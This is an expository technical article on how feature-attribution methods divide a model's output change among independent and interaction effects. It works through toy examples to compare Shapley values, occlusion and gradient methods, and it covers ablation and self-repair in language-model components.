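# Attribution scores that credit uninvolved inputs or do not add up to the interaction effect

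## What an attribution score divides up

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model, such as an image classifier, a credit-scoring system or a language model. These methods treat the model as a function f that takes a list of inputs x1, …, xn (pixels, words, the fields of a loan application) and returns one number, such as the score for one class. They give each input an attribution score, which is meant to be that input's share of the output in this one case. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

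Inputs that act together are particularly difficult for attribution methods. Suppose a classifier's score rises only when two words occur in the same sentence. The method must still assign a separate number to each word, and it can err by crediting a third word or by assigning numbers that do not add up to the rise. Before asking which methods make these errors, we need to define precisely what is being divided.

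### Baselines and missing inputs

Attribution scores divide up the change in a model's output between a baseline, which is a reference input that stands for "absent", and the actual input. The raw output would be a poor choice to divide up, because a model returns some number even for an empty input. Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines: a vector of zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the medium, such as a blurred copy of an image. For text, Merrick and Taly (2019) give the empty string as an example in *The Explanation Game*. Merrick and Taly call a set of attributions additive when the scores and the reference output sum exactly to f(x), the output for the actual input.

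Many methods also need the model's output when only some inputs are present. A trained model usually can't be run this way, since it requires a value for every input. The value function, v(S), is the rule for handling the missing inputs, where S is the set of inputs that count as present. The simplest rule runs the model on a composite input, with the actual values inside S and the baseline values everywhere else, and subtracts the model's output at the baseline. This makes v zero when no inputs are present and equal to the whole output change when all of them are. Other value functions average over many reference inputs, or fill in the missing inputs with values that tend to accompany the known ones. Sarpong and Commey consider the choice of value function to be often the most consequential modelling choice in attribution based on Shapley values, a method discussed below.

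A small example makes all of this easy to compute. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, imagine a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book,

where each input is 1 if the object is in the scene and 0 if it is not. Add a fourth input, window, which does not appear in the formula at all. All four objects are in the scene, and the baseline is the empty scene. The score then goes from 0 to 5, and that 5 is what the attribution scores have to explain.

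### Independent and interaction effects

The formula makes it fairly clear that 3 of the 5 points come from the book alone and 2 from the desk, lamp and book together. A neural network has no formula this easy to read, so the definition has to use only the network's outputs.

The independent effect of an input is v of that input by itself. For a pair, the interaction effect is whatever is left of the pair's joint value after subtracting the two independent effects:

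H({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}).

Larger sets follow the same pattern: take v(S) and subtract the effects of all the smaller sets inside S. The remainder is the part of the output change that appears only when every member of S is present. Written directly in terms of v, the repeated subtractions become an alternating sum over all subsets T of S, by the counting rule known as inclusion and exclusion:

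H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. For three inputs this means the value of the triple, minus the values of the three pairs, plus the values of the three single inputs. The singles come back with a plus sign because subtracting three pairs removes each single twice, when once was enough.

H(S) is the Harsanyi dividend of S, after the economist John Harsanyi, who worked on cooperative games. The same quantity also goes by the name of Möbius transform, for instance in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025). Because each dividend is a remainder, the dividends of all the subsets of a set add back up to that set's value. Applied to the full set of inputs, this gives

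output change = sum of all independent effects + sum of all interaction effects.

In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) describe the output change as a sum of interaction "pots", each belonging to a specific set of inputs.

The study-room example has four inputs, so there are sixteen subsets to check. The table covers them in eight rows, each giving the output with and without the window.

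| Objects present | Output | Output with window added | Effect of exactly this set (no window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| book | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| desk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| book, desk | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| book, lamp | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| desk, lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| book, desk, lamp | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The last entry is 5 − 3 − 3 − 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 2. The pair of book and desk has no effect of its own because its output of 3 is the same as the book's alone. Every set that includes the window has an effect of zero. In its alternating sum, each subset without the window cancels with the same subset plus the window, because the two have equal outputs and opposite signs. The only nonzero effects among the sixteen subsets are an independent effect of 3 for the book and an interaction effect of 2 for desk, lamp and book.

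A positive effect of this kind behaves like a logical AND. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes each Harsanyi interaction as an AND relation among its members. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a face detector in which eye, nose and mouth form one pattern. Replacing any of the three with its baseline value removes the pattern's whole contribution.

All these numbers, including the interaction effect, depend on the baseline as well as on the model and the input. Suppose the reference scene already contains the desk and the lamp, but no book. The reference scene still scores 0 and the output still changes by 5, but adding the book now accounts for the whole change. The interaction effect is gone, although the function and the scene being explained are the same as before.

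### The same effects as Taylor terms

A Taylor expansion gives a second way to obtain the same quantities, which matters because many attribution methods use derivatives and never mask an input. The expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms around a chosen point, here the baseline b. Each term is a constant, fixed by the derivatives at b, times a product of powers of the distances x1 − b1, x2 − b2 and so on. One can group the terms by the exact set of inputs they contain, so that (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2) and (x1 − b1)²(x2 − b2) both belong to the group for {1,2}, while (x1 − b1)² belongs to the group for input 1.

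Deng and colleagues proved that the pile for S sums to the Harsanyi dividend of S. Setting an input to its baseline value makes its distance from the baseline zero, so every term that contains it becomes zero. If only the inputs in T keep their actual values, the remaining terms are those whose inputs all lie in T. The output change for T is therefore the sum of the piles for all the subsets of T. The Harsanyi dividend is the only quantity with that property for every T, so each pile must equal the corresponding dividend. The study-room formula is already a polynomial around zero, so it needs no expansion. Its term 3·book is the pile for the book, and 2·desk·lamp·book is the pile for the triple.

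The theorem applies only to differentiable functions that equal their Taylor series at the input in question. Networks built from ReLU units, which return zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged, have kinks and do not qualify. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and use networks with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to give insight into the ReLU case. The alternating sum only requires running the model, so it is the safer definition. The Taylor version is more informative in one respect, because it separates x1·x2 from x1²·x2. The alternating sum combines these two terms, which some methods divide differently.

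Deng and colleagues rewrote the scores of fourteen attribution methods as weighted sums of these independent and interaction effects. In this formulation, the methods differ mainly in the weights, which determine how much of each effect is assigned to each input.

### The Shapley value

The best-known set of weights comes from Lloyd Shapley's work in the early 1950s on dividing the gains of a coalition among its members. Start from the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, in some order. Each switch changes the output by a certain amount, the marginal contribution of that input in that order. The Shapley value of an input is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by the set S of inputs already in place when input i arrives gives the usual formula, in which the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i:

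φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point.

Four objects can be added in 24 orders. The book adds 5 points in the 8 orders where the desk and the lamp are both already there, and 3 points in the other 16, for an average of 88/24, or 3.67. The desk adds 2 points only in the 8 orders where it comes after both the book and the lamp, so it averages 0.67. The lamp also averages 0.67, because it adds 2 points only when it comes after both the book and the desk. The window never adds anything, so its average is 0.

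| Input | From the independent effect of 3 | From the interaction effect of 2 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 3 | 2/3 | 3.67 |
| desk | 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| lamp | 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| window | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores sum to 5 when written as exact thirds. The middle columns show the general rule. An interaction effect enters the output when the last member of its set arrives, so in any single order that member gets the whole effect. Over all orders, every member is last equally often, so each gets an equal share on average. The Shapley value of i is therefore the sum of H(S)/|S| over all the sets S that contain i. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) treats this equal division as proof that the Shapley value is a fair assignment.

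The more traditional defence of the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms at once: an input that never changes v gets zero (dummy), two inputs that always contribute equally get equal scores (symmetry), the scores sum to the full output change (efficiency), and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each (linearity). These axioms are stated in terms of v, however, which the analyst chooses. Merrick and Taly found that several methods based on Shapley's axioms gave significantly different scores for the same input, even when computed exactly, because each method filled in missing inputs differently.

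Equal division is also open to challenge. Belahcen and Mussard object that it ignores how an interaction builds up between the baseline and the actual input. In their example, a loan applicant opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history, and the two changes together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. They argue that if the joint gain only becomes available once the account exists, the account should get more than half of it, and their method shifts 7.4% of the total score change to the account. Whether enabling a joint effect should get more credit than completing it depends on what one wants from an explanation, and the four axioms do not settle it for someone who rejects the symmetry built into v. The objection does not affect the study room example, because the product desk·lamp·book is symmetric in its three inputs however one moves between 0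 and 1. The scores 3.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0 are therefore a reasonable standard for judging other methods.

Computing these numbers exactly requires evaluating all 2^n subsets, which is feasible for the study room's sixteen but not for an image with hundreds of patches. In practice, software estimates Shapley values, for instance by sampling random orders and averaging the marginal contributions, as Merrick and Taly describe.

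### Negative interactions

So far the joint effect has been a bonus. It can just as well be a deduction. Take an alarm that goes off if either of two smoke detectors trips, the logical OR:

f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2.

With a baseline of zero, the output is 1 when either detector trips alone and also when both trip. Each independent effect is therefore 1, and the interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Together, the three effects add up to the output, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The interaction effect is negative because the detectors are redundant. Once one has tripped, the other adds nothing, so the −1 corrects for counting the same alarm twice.

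The Shapley value splits the −1 equally between the two detectors, as it would any other effect, so each scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The logical AND, f = x1·x2, has no independent effects and an interaction effect of +1, so each of its inputs also scores 1/2. The attribution scores are therefore the same whether either input is enough alone or both are needed, and only the independent and interaction effects distinguish the two cases.

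A negative interaction effect between two inputs can indicate either redundancy or antagonism, as Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*. The common practice of reading positive effects as synergy and negative ones as redundancy is therefore unreliable for negative scores. In the function x1 − x1·x2, for example, the first input raises the output by 1 unless the second is present to block it. The interaction effect is −1, the same as for OR, where the inputs are redundant. The independent effects distinguish the two functions, since they are 1 and 0 here but 1 and 1 for OR. Kim and colleagues use a separate redundancy score, which is high when one input alone has a strong positive effect and adding the other barely changes it.

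Pairwise scores can also miss an interaction entirely. Three-way XOR returns 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Suppose all three are 1, and the value function replaces each missing input with a fair coin flip. If any input is missing, the average output is 1/2. No single input or pair therefore has any effect, and the whole change from 1/2 to 1 is the effect of the triple. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use this function to argue that one signed number per pair cannot represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions together. With an all-zero baseline instead of coin flips, each single input has an effect of +1, each pair −2 and the triple +4, and these effects sum to the output change of 1.

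## The two requirements, and why checking the total is not enough

Because Deng and colleagues write attribution scores as weighted sums of effects, both ways of going wrong become conditions on the weights. An independent effect can count as the effect of a set with one member, which leaves a single formula for every method:

a(i) = Σ w(i,S) · H(S).

Here a(i) is the score of input i, the sum runs over all non-empty sets S of inputs, and the weight w(i,S) is the fraction of the effect of S that the method gives to input i. For the Shapley value, which splits each effect equally, w(i,S) = 1/|S| for members of S and 0 for all other inputs. The weights have to come from the method's formula, because we can't tell from a score of 3.67 for the book how much of it came from each effect.

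The two requirements are:

- no unrelated allocation: w(i,S) = 0 for every input i outside S;
- complete allocation: the weights w(i,S), summed over all inputs i, equal 1 for every set S whose effect is not zero.

Together, the two requirements mean that an independent effect goes entirely to its own input, but they allow an interaction effect to be divided in more than one way. The table shows six ways of dividing the 2 points that the desk, the lamp and the book produce together in the study-room example.

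| Division of the 2 points | book | desk | lamp | window | Sum | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a third to each member | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | none |
| everything to the book | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | none |
| a quarter to each object | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | no unrelated allocation |
| a quarter to each member | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | complete allocation |
| the whole effect to each member | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | complete allocation |
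| the whole effect to each object | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | both |

Giving all the credit to the book satisfies both requirements, though it may look unfair to the desk and the lamp. The requirements do not specify how to divide an effect among the members of a set.

Deng and colleagues state the requirements for single Taylor terms, which is stricter than stating them for sets. The function x1·x2 + x1²·x2 has two terms that contain the same inputs, each worth 1 when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is zero. A method that allocates 1.5 from one term and 0.5 from the other matches the set's interaction effect of 2 but allocates the wrong total for each term.

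Weights for whole sets also fail when terms cancel. At the same point, x1·x2 − x1²·x2 has an interaction effect of 0. Integrated Gradients, which averages the output's slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input, still gives the two inputs scores of −1/6 and +1/6. It divides each term completely among its members, but splits the first equally and the second two to one, so the shares do not cancel. No fraction of zero equals 1/6, so only weights on the separate terms can describe these scores.

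### Errors that cancel in the total

Completeness, another name for the efficiency axiom, constrains only the sum of all scores. It follows from complete allocation, because if the shares from each effect add up to that effect, all the shares together add up to the sum of the effects. But completeness does not imply complete allocation, because a surplus in the shares from one effect can offset a shortfall in the shares from another.

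For f = x1·x2 − x3·x4, with all four inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the interaction effects are +1 and −1, and the output change is 0. A method that gives each input the whole effect of its interaction produces the scores 1, 1, −1 and −1. These sum to 0, so they satisfy completeness. But the scores for x1 and x2 sum to 2, although their interaction effect is 1, and the scores for x3 and x4 sum to −2, although theirs is −1. The Shapley values are half as large, at 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and −1/2.

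The output change need not be zero for this to happen. Under the same rule, the sum of the scores exceeds the output change by

Σ (|S| − 1) · H(S),

because a set of size |S| receives its effect |S| times instead of once. For 2·x1·x2 − x3·x4·x5, again at ones, the excess is 1·2 − 2·1 = 0. The scores are 2, 2, −1, −1 and −1, and both their sum and the output change are 1. If the first coefficient were 3 instead of 2, the scores would sum to 3 and the output change would be 2, so the error would show. A correct total in a single case is therefore weak evidence that a method counts every effect once.

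### Inputs that matter somewhere else

The dummy property is also weaker than the ban on unrelated allocation. Every effect that includes an unused input, such as the window, is zero, so a method that obeys the ban gives that input a score of zero. But the dummy property covers only inputs the model never uses, and a method can also wrongly credit an input that the model uses for something else.

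Suppose a method gives each of the four objects in the study room a quarter of the joint effect. The window's score is then 0.5, which violates the dummy property. If the formula also had a term 0.1·window, the window's score would be 0.6. Of that, 0.5 would still be misplaced, but the dummy property would no longer apply, because the window would affect the output. In an image classifier whose output depends at least slightly on every pixel, the dummy property doesn't constrain any of the attribution scores.

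### When the familiar properties are enough

If an attribution method satisfies the linearity axiom for a fixed input and baseline, requiring the dummy property and completeness on every possible function, not just on one model, closes both gaps. Together, these two properties are then equivalent to the two requirements.

The proof splits the function f into pieces, one for each nonempty set S of inputs. The piece g(S) is the alternating sum that defines H(S), treated as a function of the inputs in S while the baseline stays fixed. It depends on no input outside S, is zero at the baseline, and equals H(S) at the actual input. The function f is the sum of all these pieces and the constant f(b), its output at the baseline. In the study room example, the only nonzero pieces are 3·book and 2·desk·lamp·book.

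When the method is applied to a single piece g(S), every input outside S is unused, so by the dummy property it gets zero. The output change of g(S) is H(S), so by completeness the scores of the inputs in S sum to H(S). By linearity, the scores for f are the sums of the scores for the pieces, and the constant adds nothing because it uses no inputs. The scores for each g(S) are therefore the shares of H(S) that the method assigns to the inputs, and they meet both requirements.

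Conversely, suppose the shares meet the requirements. If f does not depend on input i, every piece that includes i is zero everywhere, and the remaining pieces add nothing to i's score, so i scores zero. The shares add up to the sum of all the effects, which is the output change. The same argument works for single Taylor terms if f is a polynomial. For an infinite series, it also requires linearity to hold for infinite sums.

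Running the method on a single term reveals both earlier errors. On x1·x2 alone, the method that gives every member the whole effect assigns 1 to each input, for a total of 2, but the output changes by only 1. On 2·desk·lamp·book alone, the window is unused, so its score of 0.5 violates the dummy property.

Linearity matters here because it rules out rescaling the scores to correct their total. Giving every member its whole effect produces the scores 5, 2, 2 and 0 for the study room, which sum to 9 instead of 5. Multiplying every score by 5/9 gives 2.78, 1.11, 1.11 and 0. This corrects the total for any function whose raw scores do not sum to zero, and it leaves zeros at zero, so the dummy property still holds. But the book now scores less than the 3 points it contributes on its own, which no division of the joint effect into shares between 0 and 1 could produce. The rescaled method is not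 linear, because the multiplier depends on the function.

### Verdicts on fourteen methods

Deng and colleagues judged fourteen methods by the two requirements and by a third principle, low approximation error, which requires the scores to cover nearly all the terms of the Taylor expansion. The table lists the results from their preprint.

| Method | How it computes scores | Low approximation error | No unrelated allocation | Complete allocation |
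|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | slope of the output at the input, times the input | no | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM | activations in a convolutional layer, weighted by average slopes | no | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | average slope between baseline and input, times the distance | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected Gradients | Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines | yes | yes | yes |
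| Occlusion-1 | output change when one input returns to its baseline value | yes | yes | no |
| Occlusion-patch | the same for an image patch, with one number for all its pixels | yes | no | no |
| Prediction Difference | Occlusion-1 averaged over sampled replacement values | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley value | average marginal contribution over all orders | yes | yes | yes |
| LRP-ε | backward pass through the layers, in proportion to weighted inputs | no | yes | yes |
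| LRP-αβ | the same, with positive and negative contributions kept apart | yes | no | yes |
| Deep Taylor | LRP-αβ with the positive contributions only | yes | no | yes |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | backward pass in proportion to differences from the baseline | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | the same, with positive and negative differences kept apart | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepSHAP | backward pass with Shapley values inside each layer | yes | yes | yes |

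Eight methods fail at least one principle, and five of them fail at least one of the two requirements. Of these five, the three occlusion-style methods count interaction effects more than once, and Occlusion-patch also credits pixels for their neighbours' effects. The other two, LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, can move an effect from one group of units to another.

The "yes" for Gradient×Input under complete allocation is misleading. In the study-room formula, the slopes at the full scene are 5 for the book, 2 for the desk, 2 for the lamp and 0 for the window. Since every input is 1, these are also the scores, and they match those of Occlusion-1 with the empty scene as baseline. Yet the table marks only Occlusion-1 as failing complete allocation, because Deng and colleagues expand the function around the actual input when they analyse Gradient×Input. Each score is then one first-order term that goes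 entirely to its own input, and everything the method leaves out counts as approximation error. If effects are measured from the baseline instead, Gradient×Input allocates 6 points from an interaction effect of 2 and fails complete allocation. The same caution applies to LRP-ε, which Deng and colleagues treat as equivalent to Gradient×Input in ReLU networks.

For the other five backward-propagation methods, the theorems cover one layer at a time, with a single unit as the output and the units of the previous layer as the inputs. A method can meet both requirements at every layer and still violate them for the whole network. Suppose one hidden unit computes "x1 or x2", another computes "x1 or not x2", and the output is 1 when both hidden units are 1. The output then always equals x1, so x2 has no effect on it. Let the baseline be zero and both inputs be 1. The first hidden unit rises from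 0 to 1 while the second stays at 1, so the Shapley value at the output gives the full credit of 1 to the first unit. At that unit, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between x1 and x2, so x2 gets 1/2. A "yes" for DeepSHAP therefore does not guarantee that it avoids unrelated allocation in a network with several layers.

Deng and colleagues also checked their derivations numerically for seven of the methods, none of them a backward-propagation method. They trained two kinds of model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits: a polynomial of degree two and a small three-layer network with smooth sigmoid units. For each method, they compared the scores it produced with the scores predicted by the derived formula. The fitting error is the length of the difference between the two score vectors, as a percentage of the length of the vector the method produced, averaged over inputs.

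On the polynomial, every method had zero error except Integrated Gradients (0.12%) and Expected Gradients (0.16%), whose errors come from approximating an integral. On the sigmoid network, errors ranged from 0% for Gradient×Input to 2.69% for Prediction Difference. The error was 2.46% for Occlusion-1 and 1.18% for the Shapley value.

These numbers support the algebra only under favourable conditions. The predicted scores used only first- and second-order Taylor terms, and the baseline was the input itself plus random noise. A short expansion is most accurate close to the point it starts from, so the small errors are little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be with a distant baseline such as a black image. The error for Gradient×Input had to be zero because the derived formula is the method's own definition.

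Deng and colleagues caution that satisfying all three principles does not make a method ideal. The six methods that satisfy them can still disagree about the same effect. For the term x1²·x2·x3², Integrated Gradients assigns the three inputs 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 of the effect, in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value assigns each of them 1/3. In further experiments, methods that satisfied all the principles usually predicted the effect of perturbing the input better, and they placed their highest scores inside the target object's bounding box slightly more often. Neither result directly validates the requirements, and Deng and colleagues note that the network did not necessarily rely on the region a person would mark as the object.

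### How the requirements changed between versions

*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, the 2021 precursor to this work, covered seven methods and had a single principle of "correct contribution assignment", which the later preprint replaced with the two requirements. The 2021 paper also required an unbiased choice of baseline, which is not among the later preprint's three principles. A method can therefore satisfy all three with a badly chosen baseline, such as the reference scene that already contains the desk and the lamp.

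Deng, Zou and colleagues published the journal version, *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions*, in July 2024. Its abstract puts more emphasis on using the principles to choose between methods. The SJTU XAI Lab, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University group behind the work, calls the principles a "sanity check" on its page for the article and states the two requirements for whole sets of inputs instead of single Taylor terms. The lab also counts seven methods that fail at least one principle, compared with eight in the preprint.

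A more consequential change came from outside the group. Tang, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), in *TaylorPODA*, took over the Taylor framework and replaced the principles with three postulates:

- precision: the independent effect of an input goes entirely to that input and to no other;
- federation: an interaction effect goes only to members of the set that produces it;
- zero-discrepancy: the baseline output plus all the scores equals the model's output.

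The precision postulate imposes both requirements on independent effects, and federation prevents interaction effects from being credited to unrelated inputs. Zero-discrepancy is the same as completeness, so it does not require the scores for each interaction effect to add up to that effect. The scores 1, 1, −1 and −1 for x1·x2 − x3·x4 satisfy all three postulates in that case, although they count each effect twice. The method Tang and colleagues propose avoids this problem because the shares it uses for each interaction effect must sum to one.

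The weaker wording affects how Tang and colleagues read their experiments. They measured the discrepancy, the sum of the scores minus the output change, on 100 held-out samples from each dataset. It was always zero for their own method and for SHAP, their label for methods based on the Shapley value. They took this as a sign that both methods allocate the Taylor terms without redundancy or omission. A zero discrepancy does not guarantee that by itself, although the formulas for the two methods do.

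They also read a positive discrepancy as overlapping credit and a negative one as credit the method failed to assign. This reading is unreliable when an interaction effect is negative. In the smoke-alarm function x1 + x2 − x1·x2, giving each detector the whole interaction effect of −1 cancels its independent effect of 1, so both detectors score 0. The output change is 1, so the discrepancy is −1. It arises because the method subtracted the interaction effect twice, though this reading would attribute it to unassigned credit.

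## Removing one input at a time

The simplest attribution method takes away one input and records how far the output falls. Deng and colleagues call it Occlusion-1, and it gives input i the score

a(i) = f(x) − f(x with input i at its baseline value).

Removing one input at a time from a model with n inputs takes n + 1 runs, one with all the inputs and one with each input removed, whereas computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on all 2^n subsets of the inputs.

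With every input present, the output change is the sum of all the effects H(S). Returning input i to its baseline wipes out the effects of the sets that contain i and leaves the others alone. The score is therefore

a(i) = Σ H(S), summed over all sets S that contain i.

The weight w(i,S) is 1 for every member of S and 0 for every other input. Occlusion-1 therefore never credits an input outside S, but it credits each member with the full effect of S, so the effect is counted |S| times in total.

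In the study room, removing the book lowers the output from 5 to 0, because this removes both the book's own 3 points and the 2-point interaction effect. Removing either the desk or the lamp lowers the output by 2, and removing the window doesn't change it. The scores are therefore 5, 2, 2 and 0. Their sum is 9, which is 4 more than the output change, because the interaction effect is counted three times instead of once.

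The Shapley value also uses these numbers, but only for the orders in which an input arrives last. Each order has just one last input, whereas Occlusion-1 treats every input as last at once.

Multiple counting can also change the ranking, because it inflates the effects of large sets of inputs more than those of small ones. For f = x1 + 2·x2·x3·x4·x5, with every input at 1 and a baseline of zero, Occlusion-1 gives x1 a score of 1 and each of the others 2. The Shapley values are 1 for x1 and 0.5 for each of the others, which reverses the order. Rescaling the Occlusion-1 scores to the right total would not correct the ranking.

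Prediction Difference Analysis replaces the fixed baseline value with many sampled ones and averages the drops. Suppose a coin flip determines whether a removed object stays in the study room. The scores are then 2.5, 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 4.5. When a separate coin flip determines whether each of the four objects stays, the average output is 1.75, so the output change to explain is 3.25. Averaging reduces the surplus but does not remove its cause, because Deng and colleagues prove that each member still receives the whole interaction effect for every sampled value.

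The sampling can also take the other inputs into account. If every scene with a book and a lamp also has a desk, each draw puts the desk back, and the desk's resulting score of 0 reflects the data as much as the model.

### Totals that are too small

When the interaction effect is negative, the same mechanism makes the scores add up to less than the output change. If both smoke detectors have tripped, removing either one leaves the alarm on, so each scores 0. The output change is 1, but the scores add up to 0 because the method counts the negative interaction effect twice.

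With k detectors, any one of which is enough, v(S) is 1 for every non-empty set. The alternating sum then gives each of these sets an effect of +1 if it has an odd number of members and −1 if it has an even number. Three detectors have three independent effects of +1, three pair effects of −1 and a triple effect of +1, for a total of 1. Each detector belongs to two of the pairs and to the triple, so it scores 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. For any k above 1, the effects of the sets containing a given detector cancel in the same way. The Shapley value instead gives each detector 1/k.

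Suppose the output is 1 when at least m of k inputs are present and 0 otherwise, and all k are present. If m is smaller than k, removing any one input leaves the output at 1, so every score is 0. If m equals k, removing any one input changes the output to 0, so every score is 1. The scores therefore sum to either 0 or k, but removing all the inputs changes the output by 1, so the total is always wrong when there is more than one input.

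In a forum post on attributing to interactions, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the everyday example of a classifier that detects French text. Swapping one word of a long French sentence for an English word barely changes the classifier's output. Each word therefore scores close to zero, although the words together fully determine the output. Rescaling the scores cannot help here either, since a multiple of zero is zero.

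### Removing parts of a language model

Researchers also use this procedure on the internal parts of language models. Most of these models are transformers, which are built from attention heads that move information between positions in the text and MLP layers that process each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on another prompt (resample ablation). The resulting drop in the correct token's logit is an Occlusion-1 score, with components in place of inputs and the replacement output as the baseline.

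The running sum also makes it possible to measure a component's direct effect, the amount the component itself adds to the token's logit. Ablating the component should lower the logit by at least that much, since ablation also removes anything later components would have used from it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect.

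Later layers compensated for the lost logit. Typically, one later attention layer added more to the leading token's logit than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. This compensation was strongest for middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, the random disabling of units during training, caused such compensation, but this model was trained without it.

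In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on general text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. In their main experiment, they ablated each head of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training data. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the final logit that is not lost when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

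Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and scales up what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as only a rough indication. This happens without another component taking over the head's function, so a low ablation score can partly reflect the model's normalisation.

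### Backups and counterweights

Two arrangements can make a component's ablation score smaller than its direct effect. Suppose component P adds 1 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. A second component might be a backup that adds 0.7 only when P is absent. Or it might subtract 0.7 whenever P is present, an arrangement Rushing and Nanda observed in individual neurons.

| Second component | Output change | P's direct effect | P's ablation score | Second component's ablation score | Sum of ablation scores |
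|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| backup | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| counterweight | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

The interaction effect is −0.7 in both rows, and both totals fall short by that amount. Ablating P alone cannot distinguish the two arrangements.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally comes from counterweights. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues turned these neurons' signal down in steps instead of deleting them, going from its normal strength through zero to the value it takes for the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough, then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change in signal.

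Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were proportional to signal strength. Of 81 downstream directions (single neurons or fixed combinations of weights), 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the main signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. The researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well and that the response levels off outside the tested range. They had selected the directions for their link to words such as "true" and "false", so 52 out of 68 is not an estimate of how many components in general work against the signal.

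*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more mixed results from removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. The backup heads' response grew, while suppression by another group of heads fell almost to zero. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, suppression still weakened, as it would if the suppressing heads were counterbalancing the retrieval heads, but the backup heads hardly responded. Whatever triggers the backup heads must therefore reach them by another route, so a single explanation for all self-repair looks doubtful.

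### What single removals miss in a circuit

A circuit is a set of components that together account for some behaviour of a model. The best-studied example handles indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads write the correct name to the output, and eight other heads serve as backups.

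*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this redundancy hides the effect of ablation. In the intact model, the correct name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Ablating all three name movers at once reduced this margin by only 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times the total damage of ablating each one alone.

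Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. The smoke alarm with an unused window added is a simple example. When both detectors are tripped and the window is present, the second detector and the window have the same value (1), slope (0) and removal score (0). After the first detector is removed, removing the second lowers the output by 1, but removing the window still has no effect.

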